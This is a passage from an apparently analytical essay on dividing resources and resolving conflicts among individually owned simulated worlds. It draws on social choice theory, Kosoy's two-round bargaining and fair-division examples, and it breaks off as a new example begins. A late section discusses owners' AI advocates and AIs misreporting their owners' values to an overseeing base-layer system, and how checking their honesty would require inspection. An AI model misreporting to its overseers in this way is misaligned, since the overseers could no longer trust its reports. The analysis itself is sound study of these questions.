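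Another approach keeps a group preference but allows cycles, so the group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) shows that when groups can choose mixtures of the basic options, some rules satisfy Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions while treating everyone alike. This works only for certain kinds of preferences over mixtures, and it still aggregates preferences.

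Aggregation is therefore unnecessary when everyone's favourites are feasible together, which selfish preferences alone don't guarantee. Selfishness helps because Ann then has no preference about Ben's world, but there may still be too few resources for both worlds. Selfishness isn't strictly necessary either. If Ann wanted Ben to have a lively world, (quiet, lively) would still be best for both of them. But if she wanted his world to be quiet too, no amount of computing power would satisfy them both.

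### Could there be enough for everyone?

Yampolskiy imagines the superintelligence in charge of the base layer "allocating non-conflicting resources" to the universes. Whether their allocations conflict depends on the total supply, the number of owners and how much each owner can use. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's picture of infinitely many beings in simulated paradises, but a finite supply of matter and energy couldn't give each of them the same amount, however small.

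Bostrom's estimate is a more useful starting point. One trillion universes would allow about 125 for each person now alive. If nobody could use more than that, everyone could have their favourites at the same time, and nobody would have to decide who gets what.

This margin could disappear if the number of owners grows. After seven doublings there would be 128 times as many people and less than one universe each. Ten trillion universes would allow only three or four more doublings. Biological populations might take centuries to grow this much, but if owners are software and copies count as new owners, it could happen very quickly. Somebody would then have to limit copying or decide how much each copy gets, and people who want many copies of themselves would disagree with people who don't.

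The resources would also arrive slowly. Most of a supercluster is millions of light years away, so its energy couldn't supply the first private worlds. Even if there were eventually enough for everyone, someone would have to decide whose world to build first and how large it could be in the meantime.

A more basic problem is that some wants may have no limit. Ann might be content with one quiet valley, but if she wants to live there for as long as possible, every extra year uses more energy. The Open-Source Wish Project's attempt to word a wish for immortality suggests that this wish is not unusual. If more is always better for Ann, then with unlimited resources she would have no favourite outcome, because another would always be better, and the proof could not begin. With limited resources, her favourite would be to have everything, leaving nothing for Ben.

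This might not matter much if extra resources soon made little difference. Suppose an owner with x universes has a satisfaction of 1 − 1/x, where 1 is complete satisfaction. An owner with 100 universes is already 99% satisfied, and the rest of the trillion could add less than one percentage point. Such owners would still disagree over the last few universes, but none of them would lose much from a bad decision. For somebody who wants as many happy inhabitants as possible, though, the value of resources might grow in proportion to their amount. To that person, 100 universes would be worth one ten-billionth as much as a trillion.

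One such person is enough to make a distributive decision necessary. Suppose Ann can use only 40 of the 100 units, while Ben can always use more. Then any division that gives Ann between 0 and 40 units and Ben the rest is Pareto optimal. Most of us would probably give Ann 40 and Ben 60. But giving Ben all 100 and leaving Ann without a world is also Pareto optimal, so the designers would need some principle of fair division to rule it out.

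## What if people care about what happens in other people's worlds?

Even with plenty of resources, Ann and Ben could still conflict. In the model of separate worlds, we also assumed that Ann ranks outcomes only by what happens in her own world, but hardly anyone does. Most of us care how our friends and children are doing, and many of us have firm opinions about how strangers should live. We will call any preference about what happens in someone else's life or world a nosy preference, even if it is kind.

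People have nosy preferences for different reasons. Suppose Ben has settled into his private world, and Ann has views about it:

- Spiteful: she dislikes Ben and wants his world to be dull.
- Moralistic: she thinks it is wrong to hunt even simulated animals and wants Ben to stop, though she has nothing against him.
- Benevolent: she is fond of Ben and wants him to drink less, because she thinks he would be happier.
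- Impartial: she wants as little suffering as possible anywhere, and Ben's world is one of the places where it might happen.

As with the quiet and lively worlds, a problem arises only when Ann's wishes for Ben's world differ from his own. Impartial preferences could be especially demanding, because Ann might want Ben's whole share of resources, and that of every other world, to go to happier beings.

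### The prude and the lewd reader

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that nosy preferences can set personal freedom against the Pareto principle. In his example, a prude and a lewd reader have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes like this:

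- Prude: nobody reads it, the prude reads it, the lewd reader reads it
- Lewd reader: the prude reads it, the lewd reader reads it, nobody reads it

If each of them has the right to decide whether he reads the book, the lewd reader gets it, because he would rather read it than leave it unread, and the prude would rather leave it unread than read it. But both would have preferred the prude to read it. Respecting both their rights and this unanimous preference produces a circular ranking: the lewd reader reading it beats nobody reading it, which beats the prude reading it, which beats the lewd reader reading it.

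Geist's (2009) lecture slides, also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, give the general theorem. If a rule must work for any combination of rankings, satisfy weak Pareto, and let at least two people each decide the group's preference over one pair of options, then for some rankings it produces a circle, which leaves no best option. This is in one way more troubling than Arrow's theorem, because Sen didn't require a full ranking of the options or the independence condition.

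The proof depends on how the two people's pairs overlap. If both people control the same pair, they can disagree about it. If their pairs share one option, they can have the rankings of the prude and the lewd reader. If the pairs don't overlap, suppose one person controls X and Y and ranks the options W, X, Y, Z. The other controls Z and W and ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Their rights put X above Y and Z above W. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W.

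Private worlds may not remove the problem, even though everyone can have a copy of the book, because the prude and the lewd reader each care whether the other reads it. Suppose the prude loses 1 unit of utility if he reads the book and 2 if the lewd reader does. The lewd reader gains 1 if he reads it himself and 2 if the prude does.

| Who reads the book in their own world | Prude | Lewd reader |
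|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only the lewd reader | −2 | 1 |
| Only the prude | −1 | 2 |
| Both | −3 | 3 |

Whatever the other does, the prude is better off by 1 if he doesn't read, and the lewd reader is better off by 1 if he does. Two AIs that each arrange the best world for their own owner will therefore produce the second row, although both owners prefer the third. Separate worlds can leave everyone with an outcome that they all rank below another feasible one.

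This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do worse if each makes their own best move than if neither does. In *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron credit Fine with noticing the connection in 1975.

The example depends on fairly extreme people, who care more about each other's reading than about their own. If the two nosy amounts were 0.5 instead of 2, switching from the second row to the third would make both people worse off, and separate worlds would work fine. One might hope that most people, once they have a whole universe to enjoy, care less about other people's worlds than about their own.

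Mild concerns can add up when there are many worlds. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a practice in their world that raises their own utility by 1 and lowers every other owner's by 0.01. Each owner gains 1 from their own practice but loses 9.99 from the other 999, so they would all be better off if everybody stopped.

### Could they make a deal?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd reader promises not to. Chang (2000) defends this solution in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, arguing that freedom of contract is itself a liberal value. In private worlds, the two AIs could negotiate the deal.

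One of Sen's objections was that such a contract is hard to enforce, since the lewd reader can't be sure that the prude reads the book. Each has an incentive to cheat, because in the table each gains 1 by breaking the deal while the other keeps it. A powerful AI could check, but it would have to look inside both worlds, which would make them less private.

Sen also objected that the deal always sacrifices people's preferences about their own lives to their preferences about other people's lives. Chang replies that this happens only when someone gives the nosy preference priority in their own values, and that forbidding the deal would be paternalistic. Chang's reply seems right for two people who both understand the deal.

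A third objection was that the lewd reader might refuse the deal on principle, because he thinks people should mind their own business. Sen would still call this a rejected Pareto improvement if both would be happier with the deal. Chang disagrees, because a person who turns a deal down after considering everything doesn't prefer it. An AI arranging private worlds would have to take a side, because it could make the lewd reader happier by ignoring his principles.

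Deals are harder for the 1,000 owners. If the other 999 give up their practice, the last owner gets 1 by keeping it and 0 by giving it up, so every owner would like to be the exception. They would need an authority that could bind all of them.

Repetition might help. Saari and Petron point out that in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players who care enough about the future can cooperate by copying each other's last move. The prude would read this month's book as long as the lewd reader had left last month's alone. Each would again need to know what happens in the other's world.

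They also propose limiting the rights themselves. A person's choice imposes a "strong" negative externality if somebody else ranks the two options in the opposite order, with at least one other option between them. They prove that everyone suffers at least one such externality in every circle of Sen's kind, and that the circles disappear if people can decide only when their choice imposes none. In the book example, though, this limit would let the prude stop the lewd reader from reading in a sealed world of his own. The test also depends on how many options there are. Worlds can differ in endless small details, so another option would nearly always fall in between, and nearly every disagreement would count as strong.

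Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. In his solution, as Suzumura (2007) reconstructs it in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a "liberal" person asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit with everyone's choices about their own affairs. Under the two readers' rights, the lewd reader reading the book ranks first, nobody reading it ranks second, and the prude reading it ranks last. A liberal prude would therefore withdraw his preference for reading the book himself over letting the lewd reader have it. The preferences that count are then no longer unanimous, so the lewd reader keeps the book.

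One liberal is enough, because the preference is no longer unanimous once one person withdraws it. Suzumura allows a well-informed umpire to work out for him which preferences to withdraw, and an owner's AI could presumably be the umpire. But the outcome hasn't changed, and both people still like it less than the alternative.

### Gibbard's shirts

Sen's solution also requires that people's rights don't conflict. Gibbard found a case where they do, even without the Pareto principle. A conformist and a non-conformist each choose a white or a blue shirt. The conformist wants the shirts to match, and the non-conformist wants them to differ. Suppose each person's preference must decide between any two outcomes that differ only in his own shirt. Then every outcome violates someone's right, because the non-conformist would rather have worn the other colour if the shirts match, and the conformist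 would if they differ.

The same thing would happen in private worlds if Ann wanted her valley to look like Ben's and Ben wanted his to look different from hers. Gibbard himself proposed protecting a preference only if the person holds it whatever the others do. Neither shirt-wearer's preference would be protected, because each depends on what the other wears.

It is odd to say that anyone's rights have been violated when both people simply got dressed. In a 1992 paper that Suzumura reprints, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura give the two men full rankings:

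- Conformist: both white, both blue, himself blue and the other white, himself white and the other blue
- Non-conformist: himself white and the other blue, himself blue and the other white, both white, both blue

Suppose neither knows what the other will do, and each picks the shirt whose worst result is less bad. Wearing white could give the conformist his last choice of outcome, while wearing blue would give him his third choice at worst, so he wears blue. For the same reason, the non-conformist wears white. The conformist then wishes he had worn white too. On Sen's definition this can count as a violation of his right, even though nobody interfered with him.

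Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura conclude that a right is better understood as a set of permitted moves in a game. For example, if two people may each choose their own shirt, any combination they end up with respects both rights. This account suits private worlds well. Ben would have the right to arrange his own world, but no guarantee that he will like how it compares with Ann's.

It doesn't solve the problem of the book, however, because the prude and the lewd reader both make permitted moves and still reach an outcome neither wants. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) reports that economists in the 1990s found several versions of Sen's impossibility for rights of this kind.

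Somebody also has to decide which moves to permit. Gotoh and colleagues use the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place. We could give the smoker a right to smoke or the non-smoker a right to clean air, and we can't determine which just by defining rights as permitted moves. The economist Michael Farrell suggested in 1976 that society should treat outcomes as equivalent when they differ only in a private matter, but he admitted that people would fight over what is private. If everyone has a private world, whatever happens inside it counts as private. That settles most cases, but not whether Ben may fill his world with lifelike copies of Ann, which needs a single answer that applies to both of them.

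One can accept Sen's proof and still doubt that it matters. Few people value freedom because it guarantees Pareto optimal outcomes, and a liberal might not care that two meddlesome readers are less satisfied than they could have been. This is a fair defense of freedom, but it helps Yampolskiy less, because he argues that private worlds are better for nearly everyone. He makes an exception for people who value worse alignment for others, which might cover both readers but not the 1,000 owners, who wish nobody harm.

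### Should the AI ignore nosy preferences?

If nosy preferences cause the trouble, perhaps an AI should ignore them. Chang describes several versions of this idea. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, about one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. A white applicant might support a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences. If external preferences also count, how well you do depends partly on how much other people like you or approve of your way of life.

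The problem gets worse as more people's preferences count. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a large majority who find even knowing that a small minority exists very disagreeable. However mild each person's prejudice is, and however much the minority would suffer, the total favours removing the minority if the majority is large enough. If every owner's preferences about every world counted, billions of people might have a say in Ben's hobbies. Their complaint would also be weaker than that of ordinary neighbours, who have to live next to him.

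Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered that ignoring them is undercounting, since it denies equal weight to the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Hart that the charge of double counting assumes what it should prove. But Chang still wants to exclude external preferences, because many of them conflict with the equal concern for everyone that makes utilitarianism attractive.

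The economist John Harsanyi at first proposed a narrower exclusion. He left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but kept the special concern people have for family and friends. He argued that our duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards Ann could oblige anyone to help her hurt Ben. He also excluded people's moral views, and later excluded all external preferences.

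Chang adds two useful qualifications. A moral view should still count when it concerns the holder's own life, so Ann's AI should keep hunting out of her world even if it can't keep hunting out of Ben's. External preferences should also count when everyone agrees on a change, which allows the prude and the lewd reader to make their deal.

Suppose Ben fills his world with conscious beings and torments them. Dworkin's rule would ignore Ann's wish that he stop, because it is an external preference. This was harmless in Dworkin's setting, where the victims were citizens and their own wish not to be tormented counted as a personal preference. Ann's concern only repeated what they could claim for themselves. But if each AI serves only its owner, the victims may have nobody to represent them, and their suffering may count only through the concern of outsiders like Ann. Ignoring external preferences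 is therefore safe only if everyone who can suffer already counts directly, and whether created minds would is a separate question.

To ignore spite and keep compassion, an AI would have to sort preferences by motive, which isn't easy even in Sen's example. Geist observes that the prude might be worried about how the lewd reader will behave after reading the book. An AI that understood people very well could perhaps identify the prude's motive, but people also disagree about which motives should count. A devout person who wants to save Ben's soul would call this compassion, and Ben would probably call it meddling. Whoever decides which motives the AI ignores has to settle such disagreements for everybody.

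### Kosoy's two rounds of bargaining

In the 2021 discussion of private utopias, Kosoy suggested ignoring nosy preferences first and bringing them back later. The tool for this is a "denosing" operator. Let x_i be everything person i experiences, x_−i everything that everyone else experiences, and y everything people care about that nobody experiences directly, such as an empty galaxy. A utility function u gives each combination a score. The operator replaces it with

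(D_i u)(x_i, x_−i, y) = max over x′ of u(x_i, x′, y)

Here x′ ranges over every possible set of experiences for the other people. Ann's new score for an outcome is the score she would give it if her own experiences and y stayed the same but everyone else's experiences were exactly as she would like. What actually happens to Ben therefore doesn't affect this score.

In the first round, everyone bargains with these altered scores, and the disagreement point is everyone's death. The AI then uses each person's original, nosy scores to work out how good the resulting deal is for them. Those values become the disagreement point for a second round, in which everyone bargains with their original scores.

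Suppose Ann and Ben each have a practice that is worth 2 to its owner and takes 3 from the other person's score. Everyone's death scores −10 for both of them. In the first round, Ann's altered score assumes that Ben has given up his practice, so she gets 2 if she keeps hers and 0 if she drops it. The same is true for Ben, so both keep their practices, and their true score is 2 − 3 = −1 each. That result is the fallback for the second round, where they can both drop their practices and get 0 each. Ann would prefer to keep hers while Ben drops his, but he would refuse because that would leave him at −3. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give 0 each.

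If each practice lowers the other person's score by only 1, the first round has the same result, but the true score is now 2 − 1 = 1 each. Dropping both practices would lower each score to 0, so both people keep their practices. In this example, the procedure keeps practices that matter more to the people who follow them than to outsiders, and removes the others.

Kosoy's procedure also gives a sensible result for the two readers. The first round gives the book to the lewd reader, for true scores of −2 for the prude and 1 for the lewd reader. The second round gives it to the prude instead, which raises the scores to −1 and 2. The procedure therefore begins with private rights and then carries out Gibbard's contract.

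The results are less appealing when only one person has something to give up. Suppose Ann has a practice worth 2 to her and −3 to Ben, who does nothing that bothers her. The first round leaves her at 2 and him at −3. She will stop only if he offers her something worth at least 2 to her, such as part of his computing power. If the practice is cruelty, Ben has to give Ann something to end it, and if he has nothing she wants, it continues.

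Kosoy would accept that risk, preferring a world where objectionable things happen far away to one where a majority can control everybody's private life. Kosoy's example was a majority that is disgusted by gay sex and wants it to happen nowhere. The second round still aggregates people's conflicting preferences about each other's worlds. Private worlds are now the disagreement point, the outcome people get if they can't agree, instead of the final answer.

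### People whom millions hate

Another participant asked Kosoy why bargaining would protect the victim if a large group wanted to simulate someone in order to punish them. Bargaining guarantees the victim only something better than death.

Suppose a hated man's life scores between 0, which is as bad as death, and 1, which is his ideal private world. Ten million people hate him, but only mildly. Each already has a private world worth 1 and would gain at most another 0.00001 if his life were as bad as possible. Nash's rule multiplies people's gains together, so these tiny increases combine into a very large one, and the hated man ends up with about 0.01.

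Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the number of enemies doesn't matter here, and the man gets about 0.99999. But Kosoy warned that huge differences in people's best cases might change this result. If the hated man bargained with a single fanatic whose score could rise from 1 to 10 if the man were made miserable, each would get only about 53% of their best case.

Denosing protects him under both rules. In the first round, his enemies' altered scores are calculated as if he were already as miserable as they want, so giving him a good life doesn't lower those scores. He gets his 1, and in the second round nobody can lower his score below that.

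The operator also makes it harder for extremists to block an agreement. Under ordinary bargaining, one person who sincerely preferred everyone's death to a future in which other people suffer at all could veto everything. Kosoy thought denosing would greatly reduce the need to filter such people out, and suggested a stronger version, which also maximises over y, for any who still needed filtering. The AI couldn't apply the stronger version to everyone, because then nobody's preferences would determine y. Another participant worried that it might ignore the preferences of altruists who fear suffering on a vast scale. Kosoy was willing to use it on people who would really choose extinction to prevent suffering, and doubted that there were many.

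### Owners who want to watch someone suffer

One person's experiences are harder to separate from another's than the formula suggests. If Ann wants to experience Ben's suffering in every detail, her experience might have to contain a simulation of Ben. Choosing Ann's experiences would then also mean choosing what a copy of Ben goes through.

The participant who raised this problem saw two ways to handle it and thought both were bad. If the AI lets Ann decide what happens to the copy, the first round gives her a copy of Ben that suffers, and this outcome becomes the fallback for the second round. Ben may be horrified, but he can stop it only by offering her something she wants more. If the AI instead treats the copy as a separate person and lets Ann imagine that its experiences suit her, she may get the opposite of what she asked for. For example, someone who wanted to experience Hitler's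 suffering might have to experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

We could forbid copies of real people, as in Kosoy's private utopias, which allow them only if the person consents. But it may be hard to define what counts as a copy of a real person, because minds might one day merge, or grow until someone alive today is only part of a larger person.

Kosoy hoped for a better operator based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of which programs the physical world is running. This operator would exclude the running of other people's minds from Ann's preferences. For the first round, almost anything she saw would then count as satisfying her wish to watch Ben suffer, since the operator could treat anything as a simulation of Ben. Kosoy admitted that the theory had a larger unsolved problem.

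The other participant suspected that Ann could get around this by describing what she wants indirectly. She could ask to see Ben suffer in circumstances that give strong evidence that it is really Ben, without mentioning the program that constitutes his mind. Blocking every such description might also block harmless wishes, such as spending an evening with the real Ben. The participants did not resolve this problem, and until someone does, a plain ban on copying people without their consent looks more dependable than the operator.

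### Does it help not to know?

A simpler approach is to keep people from finding out what happens in other people's worlds. If the prude never learns what the lewd reader is reading, he won't be upset. If he has forgotten that anything exists outside his own world, as Yampolskiy would probably prefer, he won't even know the lewd reader exists.

Whether this gives the prude what he wants depends on what he objected to. Chang cites Sen's distinction between sympathy, where another person's situation affects how we feel, and commitment, where we care about something on principle. If the prude only wants to avoid the unpleasant thought of the lewd reader enjoying the book, ignorance satisfies him completely. If he wants the book to go unread, he doesn't get what he wants, because the lewd reader is still reading it, and he also loses the chance to complain.

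The difference matters more when someone is being hurt. If Ben is tormenting people and Ann's AI hides it from her, Ann feels better but the victims still suffer. We could ask her in advance whether she would want to forget such things. Many people would say no, because they want the cruelty to stop, and forgetting would make them less likely to do anything about it.

An AI that aims at Ann's extrapolated volition has a further reason not to count her ignorance as success, because a better-informed Ann would know about Ben's victims. Harsanyi's theory leads to the same conclusion, since he wanted to count the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Kosoy's procedure at least gets this part right, because although the first round treats Ann as though all were well elsewhere, the second uses her true preferences, whether or not she ever finds out what Ben is doing.

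Kosoy suspected that most people care little about what happens far away and often pretend to care more. If so, most owners would lose very little by not knowing what happens in other people's worlds. This is easy to believe about books and shirts but harder to believe about cruelty, since people give money to prevent it in countries they will never visit.

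## Who divides the resources and enforces the boundaries?

Private worlds would all run on the same base layer, so if Ann's AI and Ben's AI need the same computing power, they can't resolve the conflict just by each serving its own owner well. Yampolskiy would leave such matters to a superintelligence that acts as the "operating system" of physical reality. Programmers write the rules that determine how much memory an ordinary operating system gives each program and what the program is allowed to access, and somebody would have to write similar rules for the private worlds.

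The rules would have to answer at least five questions:

- Who gets a world?
- How large a share of the resources does each owner get?
- What may nobody do, even in their own world?
- Who may look inside a world, and when?
- How can the rules change?

Each question needs one answer for everyone. Ann can have a forest while Ben has a town, but a rule that gives her two-thirds of the computing power can't coexist with one that gives him half.

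### Owners, inspectors and new rules

In the 2021 discussion of private utopias, Kosoy proposed that only people alive when the AI starts should take part in the bargaining. An AI can reliably identify only people who already exist, and only those people have to agree to the launch. Anyone born even a day later would have no claim of their own, and how well they fared would depend on what the first owners wanted for them.

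Another participant thought money already solved the problem of combining people's wishes, partly because nobody gets more of it by copying themselves. But someone must decide how much money each person starts with, and using today's distribution of wealth would carry today's inequality into the private worlds.

Yampolskiy hopes that what happens in a personal universe stays there, but he also calls owners' decisions "a goldmine of valuable data" for assessing the owners and improving AI alignment. These aims seem to conflict, because the data can't be useful to anyone outside unless it leaves the universe. The base layer also needs enough information about what happens in each universe to enforce its rules. A narrow automatic test for torture would reveal much less than a full recording, though people would still have to agree on what counts as torture.

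Yampolskiy also advises against letting the universes compete and evolve, because this could set superintelligences against each other in ways that even the superintelligence controlling the base layer couldn't resolve. This advice is sensible, but banning competition doesn't remove the reasons to compete, because the AIs of two owners who both want the last galaxy are still rivals.

As for changing the rules, Kosoy wanted one round of bargaining to settle everything. Suppose the owners instead renegotiate whenever a new generation arrives. Most people share their power with the newcomers, but a tenth of each generation insists on keeping whatever it has. At first the insisters hold 10% of the power. The others then share their 90% with the next generation, and a tenth of that goes to new insisters, bringing the insisters' total to 19%. By the seventh generation they hold more than half.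 Kosoy was willing to let such people keep their original share forever in return for their agreement. The participant who raised the worry later dropped it, reasoning that the first bargain would already include any better method that everyone could accept. But the first bargainers might not care what later generations want.

### Dividing computing power with Louis

Philosophers often test principles of fair division on people with expensive tastes. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) discusses Dworkin's example of Louis, who teaches himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as other people. Simulating claret need not take more computing power than simulating water, so the equivalent in a simulation would be a Louis who teaches himself to love enormous worlds where every leaf is accurate down to the cell.

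The base layer has 120 units of computing power for Ann and Louis. Each owner's satisfaction rises evenly with each unit they receive until they are fully satisfied, which takes 40 units for Ann and 120 for Louis. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything.

| Principle | Ann | Louis |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 |
| Auction with equal tokens | 40 | 80 |
| Equal satisfaction | 30 | 90 |
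| Nash's rule | 40 | 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 30 | 90 |

Equal shares are the simplest to administer, because the base layer needs only the number of owners. But Ann can't use 20 of her 60 units. If she gives them to Louis, she has 40 and he has 80.

An auction would reach the same result without relying on her generosity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains how Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island. An auctioneer gives everyone the same number of tokens and adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. Nobody should then prefer somebody else's bundle to their own, which Dworkin called the envy test. If Ann and Louis have 60 tokens each, the price settles at three-quarters of a token per unit. Ann spends 30 tokens on the 40 units she wants, and Louis spends all 60 of his on 80 units.

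When there are several kinds of resource, prices also depend on what everyone else wants. Pomona College's teaching notes, *Dworkin on equality*, point out that an apartment in Manhattan could therefore count as a share equal to a whole farm. An owner who wanted a real planet near the Sun might pay as much for it as another pays for a distant galaxy. In one exercise in the notes, two different sets of prices both pass the envy test, so even a perfect auctioneer might have to choose between them.

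Louis gets no special allowance from the auction, but bad luck might entitle him to one. Dworkin distinguished gambles people choose to take from "brute luck", such as being born blind, which nobody can insure against. He proposed an imaginary insurance market for brute luck. We ask how much cover an average person would buy if everyone faced the same risk, then collect the premiums as a tax and give the proceeds to the people who turn out to need the cover. If one owner in a hundred has a mind that needs 50 extra units to run, full cover would take half a unit from every owner.

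The economist John Roemer found that no scheme within Dworkin's framework meets all four of these modest requirements: the scheme shouldn't leave everyone worse off than some alternative would, nobody should lose when there are more resources to share, people with the same preferences and abilities should get the same, and the scheme shouldn't harm the people it is meant to help. This would matter for private worlds because their supply of resources should grow as people reach more distant stars, and that growth could conceivably leave an owner poorer.

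### What does Louis need?

A different principle would give more to people who need more. Cohen imagines a man whose legs are paralysed and who can move his arms very well but suffers severe pain afterwards. Egalitarians would want to give him a wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he is. They would also want to pay for pain medicine, even though the pain doesn't reduce what he can do. So neither resources nor well-being can be the only thing that counts. A simulation could give him healthy legs without using extra resources, and many claims of need might disappear in the same way, though claims that come from the mind itself would be harder to remove.

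Cohen would compensate people for disadvantages they could not have avoided and can't now overcome. Louis gets nothing extra, since he chose to develop his taste. Cohen also describes Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing and can afford it. Dworkin's theory gives Paul no help, because he could afford to go fishing as easily as Fred. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, since Paul can't help hating fishing. Dworkin made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, but this wouldn't cover Paul, who probably wishes only that photography were cheaper.

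This distinction seems fair but would be hard to apply in private worlds. Because Louis's AI arranges everything he sees, it could let him come to love vast worlds without ever deciding to. His expensive taste would then be unchosen, and he would have a claim to more computing power. To reject such claims, the base layer would have to study how every owner's AI had shaped that owner's tastes. Cohen jokes about an official from a Ministry of Equality who asks, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?", and here such an official would also need to see the AI's records.

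Making everyone equally satisfied, regardless of how they acquired their tastes, would be worse. Ann already loses 10 units she could use under this rule. If Louis trained himself to need 240 units for complete satisfaction, she would be left with about 17, so each owner would have a reason to become harder to please.

Bargaining gives Louis 80 or 90 units, depending on the rule, and more if he can do well without a deal. Whoever controls the computers before the talks begin therefore has a large advantage. An auction with insurance seems the best of these methods for Louis's case. It lets him use what Ann doesn't want, doesn't reward him for becoming greedier, and doesn't require anyone to examine his tastes. But it requires everyone to accept equal tokens and a common level of insurance, and people who would do better by bargaining may refuse.

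### Trade and threats

Owners could adjust their shares afterwards by trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, consider how groups with different moral views might divide the universe. If one group wants a comfortable, familiar kind of future and another wants as much total well-being as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also trade if they value different places, or differ in how long they will wait or how much risk they will take. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals with little effort and make them binding.

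Some groups could even share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But this is harder when each group always wants more resources and has a very specific idea of how best to use them. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have little to offer each other, and either might get a better deal from environmentalists, even though the two groups agree that worship is important.

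Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about threats. Suppose Ben can't bear cruelty to animals and Ann doesn't care about it. She could threaten to fill her world with suffering animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives them to her or refuses, Ben is likely to think things would have gone better if Ann had never existed. People with good moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

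Private worlds would make this threat easy to carry out, because Ann could do it in hers with her own computing power. A rule against animal cruelty would stop her, but she could look for something else that Ben hates, and the rule-makers would have to keep adding prohibitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that majority rule carries the opposite danger, since a majority could ban things that it has no use for but a minority values highly. They also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

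Taxation is another power the base layer might need. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulations of himself or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. A galaxy of this shared good is worth 1 to every person, while a galaxy of simulations is worth 1,000 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. Left alone, everyone makes simulations and gets 1,000, although each would get 1,000,000 if everyone made the shared good.

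But an owner who made simulations while the other 999,999 made the shared good would get 1,000,999, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to others. Voluntary contracts might not solve this, even with superintelligent help. Owners could even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, which would excuse them from paying for it. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, with a government that can tax people to pay for shared goods they vote for, and argues against giving individuals total control of their resources.

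The thousandfold gain depends on whether the value of both goods keeps growing in proportion to their amount. If people spent a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good regardless of price, coordination wouldn't make them spend more on the shared one. Still, private worlds with no taxation could leave everybody much worse off than they need to be, even if nobody minds what the others are doing.

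### Why owners would lie

All these methods except equal shares depend on knowing what people want, and people can often gain by misreporting it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ann gets 30 units and is three-quarters satisfied. If she claimed that she too could use all 120, the rule would give her 60, more than enough to satisfy her completely.

As a remedy, Kosoy proposed giving each person a virtual "AI lawyer" to argue for them in the bargaining. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and good negotiators would gain nothing from their skill. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, replied that a lawyer has the same incentive to lie as its client. In Kosoy's bargaining, everyone dies if there is no deal. A lawyer could therefore claim that its client considers many acceptable outcomes worse than death, which would rule them out and leave only outcomes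 the client likes better.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 units to divide. The AI gives each of them the minimum their lawyer says they will accept, then splits the rest evenly. Both would actually accept any split rather than die. If both lawyers are honest, Ann and Ben get 5 each. If Ann's lawyer claims that Ann would rather die than take less than 6, and Ben's lawyer is honest, Ann gets 8 and Ben gets 2. If both lawyers claim 6, there aren't enough units and everyone dies.

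If death is as bad for each of them as losing 100 units, and the two lawyers follow the same strategy, then at the balance point each lies about 3% of the time, and both lie in about one in 1,200 negotiations. If a failed deal only meant getting nothing, each would lie 60% of the time, and 36% of negotiations would fail. These numbers illustrate Dai's two main points, that the chance of disaster can't be zero in such a game and that a milder penalty for failure makes lying more common.

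Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were "not a very satisfactory solution" and suggested some alternatives:

- The AI could inspect uploaded minds directly.
- Perfect lie detectors could keep people honest, though they might not detect self-deception.
- The AI could learn from what people did before they had a reason to mislead it, if those records contain enough information.
- The AI could start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies.

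Economists have also designed many rules that reward honesty, but Kosoy noted that most of them rely on money, which doesn't seem to apply here.

Even if AI can learn people's values accurately, as Yampolskiy assumes, the problem remains if each person's own AI does the learning. Ann's AI might know exactly what she wants and still have a reason to misreport it to the base layer. The base layer would have to learn her values itself or check her AI's honesty, and either would give it a great deal of access to her life.

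### Steve and OldSteve

In the comments on Roko's ELYSIUM post, Thomas Cederborg described how someone could get hurt even if every person's AI Advocate represented them perfectly and nobody could break the baseline rules.

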